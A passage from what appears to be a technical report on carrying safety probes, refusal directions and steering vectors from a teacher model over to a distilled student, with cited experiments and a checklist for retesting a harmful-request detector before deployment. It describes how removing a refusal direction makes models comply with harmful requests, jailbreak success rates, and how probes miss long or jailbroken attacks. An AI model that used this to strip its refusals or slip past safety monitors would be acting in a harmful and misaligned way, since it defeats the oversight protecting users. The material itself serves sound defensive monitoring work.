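Our team's student started from Llama weights and learned from text that DeepSeek's models wrote, so it is unlikely to have inherited R1's directions in this way. It could still have learned caution or refusal from the text's content, since nobody filtered them out, but it would then represent them in Llama's coordinates rather than R1's.

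### When the effect disappears

The cat experiments used LoRA. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the preference did not transfer to the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and showed that the LoRA rank also matters. Before fine-tuning, their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, students mentioned wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512.

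The effect also depended on the prompt. Those students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the rate did not exceed 20% at any rank. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching on the LoRA add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. A student may shift along its teacher's vector only in contexts like those it trained on, so a steering test should use the deployed model's prompt format.

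These results are compatible with the similarity above 0.3 under full fine-tuning, which came from teachers steered directly with a vector. Those teachers wrote 100,000 number sequences per vector, compared with 10,000 samples in the cat experiment. Developers don't normally steer a teacher while it writes training data, so the cat experiment is probably the better guide to ordinary distillation. The optimiser also matters, since plain gradient descent failed to pass on the preference even when it reached the same training loss as Adam.

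### Learning a vector from probabilities or from text

Distillation from a teacher's full probabilities can pass on a vector much more precisely than distillation from its text. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) made the teacher by adding a trait vector to a frozen model. The student was the same frozen model with a trainable vector that started at zero. When trained to match the teacher's probabilities, the student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences. When trained on the sampled tokens alone, it fell well short even with tens of thousands of sequences.

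The difference comes from parts of the vector that hardly affect the numbers. Let λ measure how strongly a change along one direction alters the model's predictions, and let η be the learning rate. In a linear approximation, the share of the teacher's component that the student has recovered after k steps of training on probabilities is

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

If ηλ is 0.1, the student recovers nearly all of the component in 100 steps. If it is 0.001, the student recovers only 10% in the same 100 steps and needs thousands more for the rest. Chen and colleagues observed this order in practice. After 10,000 steps, the student had recovered 99% in the directions that affected the numbers most and 77% in those that affected them least.

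Sampled text adds noise because each token is one random draw from the teacher's probabilities. By the same approximation, training to convergence on N tokens leaves an error of about 1/√(λN) along each direction, where λ measures the direction's effect on predictions. A direction with a hundredth of another's effect therefore ends up with ten times the error, and needs a hundred times as many tokens to reduce its error to the same level.

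A refusal direction probably has little effect on how a model solves equations, so mathematical traces would be a poor way to transfer one to a student, even if the student and teacher are copies of the same model. But this experiment made the vector unusually easy to learn because it was the only thing the student could change, whereas a real student can match its teacher by changing any of its weights.

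### Refusal in reasoning models

Earlier work on chat models found that one direction largely controls refusal, and that removing it does little harm to general ability. In a chat model, refusal has to be determined before the first word of the answer, whereas a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, and refusal could be determined anywhere along it.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and our team's student are distilled. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned to refuse through explicit safety training that included reinforcement learning. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, they sampled five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain varied much less than answers to the same request overall, so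 the reasoning text helps determine whether the model refuses.

On some requests, the first sentence our team's student wrote seemed to determine whether it refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues took requests where the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain of thought and had the model continue from different opening sentences. For one request, the model refused all 15 times after one opening and complied almost every time after another with nearly the same meaning. The same openings had similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from different weights. The two students may have learned the same association between wording and refusal from their training text, though nobody has tested whether R1 has it too.

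The outcome settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B than in the distilled students. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may have taught the students to imitate the form of deliberation without its function. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and had safety training of its own, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The researchers also computed a refusal direction for each model, from activations at the end of the prompt or during the chain of thought. Removing this direction made all four models comply with more harmful requests, but the method worked less reliably than in the earlier work on chat models. It also typically lowered the model's score on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models is therefore harder to separate from other abilities using a single direction. Distillation is probably not the main reason, since GPT-OSS-20B isn't a distilled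 student.

### How post-training changes refusal

Those experiments didn't compare the students with their starting checkpoints. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made that comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* for models they trained themselves. They started from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and used three methods to train each to refuse. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The second added reasoning written by GPT-4o about whether a request was safe. The third was ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

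All three training methods moved the refusal direction away from the starting checkpoint's, and training on reasoning chains produced the most distinct direction in every model. This method is the closest to DeepSeek's, because the student learns from reasoning that an unrelated model wrote. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training method, though ORPO also used a different set of prompts.

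The components behind refusal also changed. In Llama, the component with the largest effect was a single attention head after ordinary fine-tuning, but a feed-forward block in the last layer after training on reasoning chains. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that one model can contain several different refusal circuits, and that the make-up of these circuits changes gradually during safety training.

The starting checkpoint's vector may still work after the direction has moved, as frozen probes did on the DeepSeek students after the safety direction rotated. But nobody in this study applied that vector to the trained models.

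Nguyen and colleagues steered each model towards refusal with its own vector. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded and the accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both without steering and at the highest steering strength.

| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning | 43% → 35% | 53% → 53% |
| Gemma, reasoning chains | 36% → 17% | 43% → 43% |
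| Gemma, ORPO | 3% → 3% | 45% → 47% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 33% → 6% | 59% → 30% |
| Qwen, reasoning chains | 32% → 31% | 65% → 59% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16% → 8% | 50% → 34% |

In Llama, half that strength cut MMLU accuracy from about 30% to between 0% and 4%, whichever training method the researchers used. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large enough that a developer can't assume a steering strength that is safe for one model will be safe for another. Gemma-2-9B is a distilled model, and Nguyen and colleagues speculate that this helped its refusal directions stay more alike across training methods, though they didn't test the idea.

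### Vectors reused between related models

Steering vectors often keep some of their effect when developers move them between models with a common ancestor. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a frozen model's mathematics, with one vector per layer. They then moved the vectors to other models of the same family and size, and measured the normalised gain:

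gain = (score with borrowed vectors − score without) / (score with own vectors − score without)

If a model scores 20 without vectors, 30 with its own and 27 with borrowed ones, the gain is 0.7, because the borrowed vectors add 7 points and its own add 10. A negative gain means the borrowed vectors made the score worse.

| Vectors from | Applied to | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
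| Base | Chat | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Chat | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base | Mathematics | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Mathematics | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Chat | Mathematics | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Mathematics | Chat | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

In all three families, steering vectors transferred better from the base model to the chat model than from chat to base. This helps a team that wants to reuse a vector from a starting checkpoint in a later model, although the gain of about a third on the mathematics models shows that heavy further training can remove much of the benefit. Transfer was worst between the chat and mathematics models, which developers trained separately from the same base.

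Some of this transfer may only reflect a shared bias towards an opening word. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same improvement. Related models could easily share such a bias, so it would be weak evidence that they share a direction for something like refusal.

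In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) computed a steering vector on a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by comparing paragraphs where the model reconsiders its approach with paragraphs where it carries out routine steps. Subtracting the vector makes the model reconsider less. They applied the same vector, unchanged, to two models made by training that student further with reinforcement learning.

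| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% → 78.4% | 39.1 → 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% → 81.6% | 76.9 → 39.8 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% → 81.2% | 35.1 → 14.5 |

The drop in reflection words is clearer evidence than accuracy that the direction still works in the successors. Accuracy depends partly on the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, since a model that reconsiders less is more likely to finish within the limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered source model scored only 18.2%.

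The choice of examples also affected the vector. Zhuang and colleagues found 541 paragraphs by searching for words such as "wait". They then had the model continue ten times from just before each paragraph, and the same behaviour recurred at least eight times for only 36 of them. At the shorter limit, a vector from those 36 gave 49.6% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for one from all 541. A vector that fails on a student may therefore have been noisy to begin with.

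### Safety vectors from teacher to student

No published study appears to have taken a refusal vector, or any other safety vector, from a teacher and applied it to that teacher's own student. Blank and colleagues came closest, but the traits they studied were animals, moods and styles. When a trait did pass to the student, the teacher was the student's own starting model with a prompt, a vector or light fine-tuning added. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed each refusal direction on the model they were testing. Ward, Sinii, Zhuang and their colleagues moved vectors between models, but those vectors all concerned reasoning, as did the features that Baek and Tegmark used for steering.

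Our team can't run the test directly, because R1 is wider than its student. Researchers could run it on a teacher and student of equal width, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the Instruct model's answers. They would steer the student towards refusal with the teacher's vector, the student's own vector and a random vector of the same length, each in a separate run. If the teacher's vector raised refusals of harmful requests nearly as much as the student's own, without raising refusals of harmless ones, the student would have kept a working version of the teacher's refusal direction. Repeating the test with a student that started from different weights would show how much the result depends on the shared starting point.

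## Moving a detector to a model of a different size

DeepSeek-R1's activation vectors are longer than those of its Llama student, so our team can't run its R1 probe on the student without changing the probe. Researchers have found two solutions. One describes each prompt by its distances to a fixed set of reference prompts, which gives a list of the same length in every model. The other fits a map from one model's activations to the other's, much as realignment does within one architecture.

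### Describing a prompt by its distances to others

Bakker and Louizos, of the chip company Qualcomm, take the first approach in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They choose k reference prompts, called anchors, and run them through the model. They then describe any prompt x by its angle to each anchor:

R(x) = [ s(g(x), g(a₁)), …, s(g(x), g(aₖ)) ]

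s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

Here g(x) is the prompt's activations from all layers, joined end to end, so nobody has to decide which layers of two models correspond. In Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, and using 600 anchors reduces this to 600 entries. An anchored probe is an ordinary linear classifier trained on R(x).

Suppose a teacher has three coordinates, its student has two, and there are two anchors, one harmless and one harmful. The probe's score is the angle to the harmless anchor minus the angle to the harmful one, and the probe flags any score above zero.

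| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful anchor | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Harmless anchor | (0, 1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| New prompt | (2, 1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Angle to harmful anchor | 35° | 37° |
| Angle to harmless anchor | 66° | 53° |
| Score | 31 | 16 |

The probe flags the prompt in both models, although none of their coordinates correspond. The score is half as large in the student, so the team might still have to reset the threshold.

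Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's activations leaves the angles unchanged, so they don't depend on the main ways a transformer's residual stream can vary freely. Adding the same vector to every activation does change them. Large coordinates dominate the angles, as they do CKA, and layers with longer activation vectors count for more because the method joins the layers without rescaling them.

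Our team couldn't convert its existing R1 probe into an anchored one. It would have to train a new probe on R1's anchor distances, using the old labelled prompts. It would then only need to run the anchors through the student, without any new labels.

### Transfer among six models

The main safety test used six chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, which comes from real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every answer as safe or unsafe. The probes learned to predict that label from the model's activations while it wrote the answer.

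Bakker and Louizos trained a probe on each of six models and applied it unchanged to the other five. For each target model, they also tried using the probe that worked best on the other source models. Choosing this probe required labels for those models but not for the target.

| Probe | AUC on BeaverTails | AUC on Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on the target | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Anchored, trained on the target | 0.949 | 0.875 |
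| Anchored, from another model (average) | 0.811 | 0.816 |
| Anchored, from the selected source | 0.864 | 0.836 |

Counting only AUC above chance, the selected probes kept 81% of the target's own anchored AUC on BeaverTails and 90% on Toxic-chat. The average across these two safety datasets was 85%, the lowest of any task in the study. Probes kept 88% when predicting whether a mathematics solution would be correct, and 91% and 99% on two kinds of trivia prediction.

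A filter that used a probe from another model would lose more performance than these figures show. With thresholds set to flag 10% of safe answers, anchored probes trained on the target model caught 82% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails and 66% on Toxic-chat. The selected probes from other models caught 64% and 53%.

Anchors do improve transfer between models of the same width. On the trivia tasks, standard probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had an average AUC of 0.480, while anchored probes averaged 0.940. Anchored safety probes transferred less evenly between the same two models. On BeaverTails, the Llama probe reached 0.829 on Mistral, but the Mistral probe reached only 0.429 on Llama, which is worse than guessing.

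### Signals that a new probe can read and a moved one can't

Bakker and Louizos also tested three models outside the original pool. For comparison, they trained a new anchored probe on each.

| Target model and task | Moved probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Toxic-chat | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Toxic-chat | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-12B, BeaverTails | 0.630 | 0.856 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Toxic-chat | 0.669 | 0.731 |
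| GPT-OSS-20B, BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.852 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, correct mathematics solutions | 0.524 | 0.787 |

The BeaverTails results are unreliable because GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 1.5% of those prompts, about three in a test set of 200. The mathematics result is more reliable because it comes from 500 problems and hardly varied between runs. GPT-OSS-20B clearly represents whether its solution is going well, but the other models' probes give wrong predictions when applied to its pattern of distances.

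GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in the mathematics test with a mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. Bakker and Louizos suggest this may have contributed to the failure, though they can't separate its effect from that of other differences. R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model but our team's student isn't, so this difference could affect any attempt to move a probe from R1 to the student.

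No measurement that works without labels reliably predicted these failures. Across pairs of models, agreement between their anchor-to-anchor distances had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with transfer AUC, and CKA did no better. In the trivia tests, transfer into a model closely followed that model's accuracy (rank correlation 0.98), but measuring accuracy requires labelled questions.

### Anchored probes after refusal training

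The same study tested whether anchors help when further training changes a model without changing its size. After two Qwen2.5 models were briefly trained on refusals, the AUC of standard XSTest probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10. The AUC of anchored probes that combined six layers fell by 0.03 to 0.04 on the 3-billion-parameter model and by at most 0.012 on the 7-billion-parameter one.

Some of that advantage may come from combining layers. Anchored probes that read one layer at a time lost 0.065 to 0.13 on the larger model, more than the standard probes did. The study didn't include a standard probe on the same six layers joined, which would have separated the effect of anchoring from the effect of combining layers.

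These results also used anchor activations saved from the original model. That works only if the updated model has the same width, so a narrower student would have to process the anchors itself. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors with the updated model, the largest loss on the smaller Qwen model rose from 0.042 to 0.065. Losses on the larger Qwen model stayed at or below 0.015.

### Translating activations with a learned map

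A team can keep its original probe by learning a map from the student's activations to the teacher's. Suppose the team fits a matrix P and a vector c so that Px + c approximates the teacher's activation on a prompt, where x is the student's activation on the same prompt. The teacher's probe then becomes a linear probe on x, with weights Pᵀw and offset w·c + b, so the map adds no computation when the probe runs. From our team's student to R1, P would have 7,168 × 4,096 entries, or about 29 million. Each prompt gives 7,168 equations, one for each entry of R1's activation, so the team would need about 4,100 prompts to determine P fully. With only a few hundred, most of P would be undetermined unless the team restricted the map.

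Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a reason to expect such maps to exist. They propose that models with the same tokeniser and training data learn the same features, which span one large shared space, and that each model represents a linear projection of that space. An input at position u in the shared space has activation Su in the first model and Tu in the second, each plus a constant, where S and T are the models' projection matrices. Their map from the first model to the second is TS⁺. S⁺, the pseudoinverse of S, reconstructs u from the first model's activation, and T then projects u into the second model.

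The reconstruction is exact only if S discards nothing that the second model keeps. Suppose the shared space has two directions, and the teacher keeps both while the student keeps only the first. A map from teacher to student can be exact, but a map from student to teacher can recover the second direction only to the extent that it correlates with the first. Running a teacher's probe on a narrower student requires a map from student to teacher. The hypothesis also doesn't cover R1 and its Llama student, because their base models came from different companies and had different tokenisers and training data.

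Bello and colleagues mapped steering vectors from Google's Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B and report that the vectors generally kept their effects. For instance, a vector that made the small model talk about dogs made the large one do so too.

### What a map loses in each direction

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured the loss from translating activations in each direction between a narrower and a wider model. They trained one map for each direction, optimizing both maps to match the other model's activations and to invert each other. To test a map, they ran the first layers of one model, translated the activations, and let the other model finish the computation. The table shows the average next-token loss in nats, where lower is better.

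| Models | Narrow alone | Wide alone | Narrow, then wide | Wide, then narrow | Wide to narrow and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

For GPT-2, mapping the wide model's activations into the narrow model's space and back barely reduced its performance. For Gemma, doing the same made the 9-billion-parameter model perform worse than the 2-billion-parameter model does alone. A teacher's probe would need the map from the narrow model's space to the wide model's, which raised the wide Gemma model's loss by 39%. The loss depends on everything the later layers use, so a probe for one broad concept could still work even if the map raises the loss substantially.

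In the smallest pair of models, probes trained on Pythia-70M and applied to translated activations from Pythia-160M were about as accurate on eight classification datasets as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Chen, Merullo and colleagues took vectors that change the language of a response and moved them from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between.

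Neither test moved a detector from a large model to a smaller one. Google says it trained both Gemma models by distillation from a larger model, so both are students, and neither is the other's teacher.

### Maps that combine several layers

The maps described so far pair one source layer with one target layer. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) did the same when they transferred interventions between models. Sudakov and colleagues instead build each target layer's activations from a mixture of all the source layers. For a given prompt, the mixture for target layer 12 might be 20% source layer 9, 50% layer 10 and 30% layer 11. Their network then translates the mixture into the target's coordinates with a linear map and a small feed-forward network that all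 layers share.

They trained these maps on about 1,000 prompts for each of the 42 ordered pairs among seven chat models with one to eight billion parameters. In a retrieval test, they checked whether the target model's real activation closest to a translated one, out of those from 300 test prompts, came from the same prompt. When translating from shallower models into deeper ones, the learned layer mixtures succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 69% when each layer drew only on the layer at the same relative depth.

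The benefit to probes was smaller, so a map can evidently match activations much better without helping a detector much. When a probe for wrong answers to trivia questions was moved from shallower models to deeper ones in the same pairs, its AUC was 0.693 with the learned mixtures and 0.664 with layers paired by depth. From deeper models to shallower ones, the AUCs were 0.658 and 0.654, a difference within experimental error.

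Sudakov and colleagues also moved refusal vectors between models. They translated one model's activations into a second model's space, subtracted the second model's refusal direction there, and translated the resulting change back. Averaged over all pairs, their map suppressed refusals better than any other they tried. The seven models include Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller models that Meta made from it, so a few of these tests applied a teacher's refusal vector to its own student, though only through a map. The average doesn't show how well the method worked on those pairs.

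### Meta's Llama models as teacher and students

Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B are the best available examples of true students narrower than their teacher. Meta says it pruned them from Llama-3.1-8B and then trained them with the output logits of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B as targets. Their widths are 2,048 and 3,072, compared with 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Sudakov and colleagues report results for each pair of models, which allows a comparison with unrelated models. The table covers maps into Llama-3.1-8B's space, which a Llama-3.1-8B probe would need to work on another model. The error is the average squared difference after rescaling each layer to a spread of 1.

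| Source model | Correct retrievals, layers paired by depth | Error, learned layer mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (student) | 80% | 0.145 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (student) | 91% | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62% | 0.158 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63% | 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 0.143 |

At similar sizes, the students match the teacher better than the Qwen models do. The gap was wider in the other direction. Translating Llama-3.1-8B's activations into the 3-billion-parameter student's space gave 96% correct retrievals, compared with 58% to 75% from Qwen and Gemma models. Belonging to the same family probably doesn't explain all of this, because the family advantage was much smaller for Qwen. Maps into Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 80% to 83% of the time from smaller Qwen2.5 models and 67% to 81% of the time from Llama models. Meta used both pruning and distillation to make the students, so their pruned starting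 weights could explain the rest as easily as distillation could.

The advantage shrinks when the map can mix layers. The one-billion-parameter student is then no closer to its teacher than Qwen2.5-7B is, as measured by reconstruction error, and Gemma 2 2B has the same error as the student, 0.145.

Results from anchored probes on the same Llama models are less encouraging. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict the correct answer to two-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and moved them between models of three sizes.

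| Probe trained on | AUC on Llama-3.2-1B | AUC on Llama-3.1-8B | AUC on Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The student's probe worked on both teachers almost as well as their own probes did, but neither teacher's probe worked on the student. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its own probe remained strong, but probes from the five other models, including its teacher, scored near or below chance when applied to Llama-3.2-3B.

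These probes detect whether a model knows an answer, and small models often don't. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of the two-choice TruthfulQA questions correctly. A small model could well recognise a request for a weapon more reliably than it recalls a fact, so the failure may not extend to probes for harmful requests.

So far, a student's closer resemblance to its teacher hasn't given the teacher's safety probes a clear advantage. Bakker and Louizos report averages for two same-family pairs, one of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B and the other of two Qwen2.5 models. On BeaverTails, anchored probes averaged 0.875 when moved within these pairs and 0.784 when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and two unrelated models, but the failed transfer from Mistral to Llama lowers the second average. On Toxic-chat, the unrelated pairs did slightly better, at 0.846 against 0.823.

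## Checking a detector before a distilled model is deployed

A team can keep an old probe, realign it or transfer one from another model. None of these is certain to work on a particular student, so the team has to test the detector on the student itself. Google and Anthropic have published a good deal about testing their probes on new kinds of prompt, but much less about testing them on new models.

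### Probes in use at Google and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes without very long prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by placing a short request before, after or within large amounts of open-source code.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
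|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging dilutes the signal in long prompts. A 500-token request that scores 5 points above the surrounding code raises the average over 900,000 tokens by only 0.003. Training on long prompts solved this problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The averaging linear probe also missed 70.5% of short attacks when known jailbreaks were applied to them.

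These tests kept the model fixed, but a reasoning student can cause a similar shift in length. The answers DeepSeek used to train its students averaged more than 5,000 tokens. A probe that averages over a short prompt could miss much more if a team also runs it on the student's reasoning.

To set thresholds, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error in which one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. They also paired the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge each request. The probe decided alone when its score was very low or very high, and passed uncertain cases to the language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

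Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and sends whatever it flags to a trained language-model classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's two-stage design adds about 1% to computation. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

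In a two-stage design, the second classifier checks only the prompts that score above the probe's threshold. If a new model pushes too many harmless prompts above the threshold, the second classifier can clear them, though this takes more compute. Harmful prompts that fall below the threshold never reach the second classifier, so a team with this design should worry most about a drop in the share of harmful prompts its probe catches.

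Neither company explains what it does with its probes when it releases a smaller or distilled model. Anthropic runs probes on all traffic to Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Opus 5, and scales its safeguards to each model's capabilities. But the cyber-safeguard sections of the two models' system cards don't say whether it refitted the probes for each model or retested existing ones. Kramár and colleagues don't discuss this in the main text of their paper either. Both companies may well run such checks internally.

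The closest public statement is about snapshots of one model, not a teacher and its distilled student. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 to test how well its safeguards resist attack, reasoning that safeguards "generally operate equivalently across model snapshots". This is plausible for snapshots taken close together but may not hold for larger updates. One such update to Mistral-7B, for example, halved the share of harmful prompts that Shire and Kim's frozen probe caught.

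### An order of checks

Our team wants to reuse its old Llama-3.1-8B probe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The first check takes little effort, and each later check helps explain or correct the earlier results.

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score the frozen probe on the student | The probe separates harmful from harmless prompts less well than before |
| Train a new probe on the student | The signal has drifted or been erased |
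| Train a classifier on the prompt text alone | The probe detects little beyond the wording |
| Reset the threshold and measure errors on other prompts | The scores have shifted, so the old threshold flags too many or too few |
| Repeat the tests on data from another source | The probe works only on prompts like those it learned from |

For the first check, the team should also score the same prompts on the old model. If the probe doesn't reproduce its original AUC there, the fault is in the code or the data, not the student. It is easy to read the wrong layer. In the widely used software that Tsatsos ran, the list of activations begins with the token embeddings, so layer 17 is at position 18 when both are counted from zero. Position 17 holds layer 16, which has the same width, so the mistake causes no error message.

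The team should also test the student in the form it will deploy, with the chat markers in place and after any quantization. Checking the full-precision student and then deploying a 4-bit copy leaves a small risk untested. Duan recommends full retesting after any fine-tuning and spot checks after quantization.

The new probe is worth training even if the frozen one still works, because it shows how much refitting could improve detection. Both probes should use the same layer and tokens, so that a gain from a better layer isn't mistaken for a gain from refitting.

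The team should train the text classifier on the same prompts as the probe. If the classifier does about as well as the probe, a good result on the first check is less reassuring, because the probe may be relying on words that any model represents. The team should also repeat this comparison on data from another source, where a probe's lead can shrink, as it did on OR-Bench.

The new threshold should come from the student's scores on harmless prompts that resemble real traffic. The team then needs to test it on separate prompts, since a threshold will always look accurate on the prompts used to set it. The last check can start with prompts from another public benchmark, but the results from Gemini suggest adding long prompts, multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks.

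After these checks, the team has four main options:

- It can reuse the probe with the new threshold if the ranking has held up and the probe clearly beats the text classifier.
- It can realign the student's activations if the signal has drifted.
- It can retrain the probe, which also corrects for drift.
- It can use a text-level guard, a separate classifier that reads prompts and answers, if no layer of the student gives a usable signal or the text classifier does as well as the probe.

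A team that has trained a new probe for the second check can deploy it as the repair. This is simpler than realignment if the team has only one probe to replace and still has its labelled prompts. Realignment makes more sense when the team has lost the labels, or has many probes at the same layer that one map could repair together. Duan instead ranks realignment first among the repairs and retraining last, because retraining needs labels.

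A team can keep a text-level guard when the model changes, because the guard never reads activations. The drawback, Duan notes, is that the guard has no access to the model's internal state before the model writes anything. This matters more for detecting signs that a model is deceiving someone than for detecting harmful requests, which are visible in the prompt.

### A million prompts a day

Suppose our team's service receives a million prompts a day, of which 200 are harmful. On the old model, the probe catches 90% of the harmful prompts and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The team moves the probe to the student without changing the threshold, and it now flags 3% of the harmless prompts.

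| | Old model | Student, old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 3% |
| Harmless prompts flagged per day | about 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| Harmful prompts caught per day | 180 | 180 |
| Share of flags that are harmful | 1.8% | 0.6% |

If the probe blocks prompts by itself, it refuses about 20,000 more harmless requests each day; if it passes flagged prompts to a second classifier, that classifier's workload triples. Under the weighting Kramár and colleagues used, two extra percentage points of false alarms are as bad as missing 20 more of every 100 attacks. For comparison, the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* would mean 500 refusals a day, but that rate is for a whole system, not its first-stage probe.

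The team can find out how many labelled prompts it needs from the usual formula for estimating a proportion. To estimate a rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the number of prompts is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000025, or about 1,500 harmless prompts. For a recall of 90% (the share of harmful prompts caught) and a margin of five percentage points, it gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 140 harmful prompts. The problem above would be easy to see in the first sample, where the team would expect about 15 false alarms at the old rate and 45 at the new one.

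Estimating a lower rate takes more prompts. For a rate of 0.05%, an estimate to within half its value takes about 31,000. Because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, the team can run a random sample of that many prompts through the probe and have people read only the flagged ones, which would number about 15 if the rate is 0.05%. To measure recall, the team has to collect harmful prompts separately, because a random sample of that size would contain only about six.

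To measure recall to within five points for each kind of request, such as weapons or break-ins, the team needs about 140 prompts of each kind. Pooling them could hide a large drop in recall on one kind, like the Llama probe's drop on historical events.

To measure a change in recall, the team should use the same harmful prompts on both models. Suppose the probe catches 126 of 140 prompts on the old model and 119 on the student, where it misses 10 it used to catch and catches 3 it used to miss. Recall has fallen by five points, with a margin of error of about five points. Separate sets of 140 prompts with the same catch rates would give a margin of nearly eight. Even with the same prompts, a five-point drop is only just detectable, so a team that can't tolerate a drop of that size needs a larger set.

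### Why benchmark scores and perplexity are not enough

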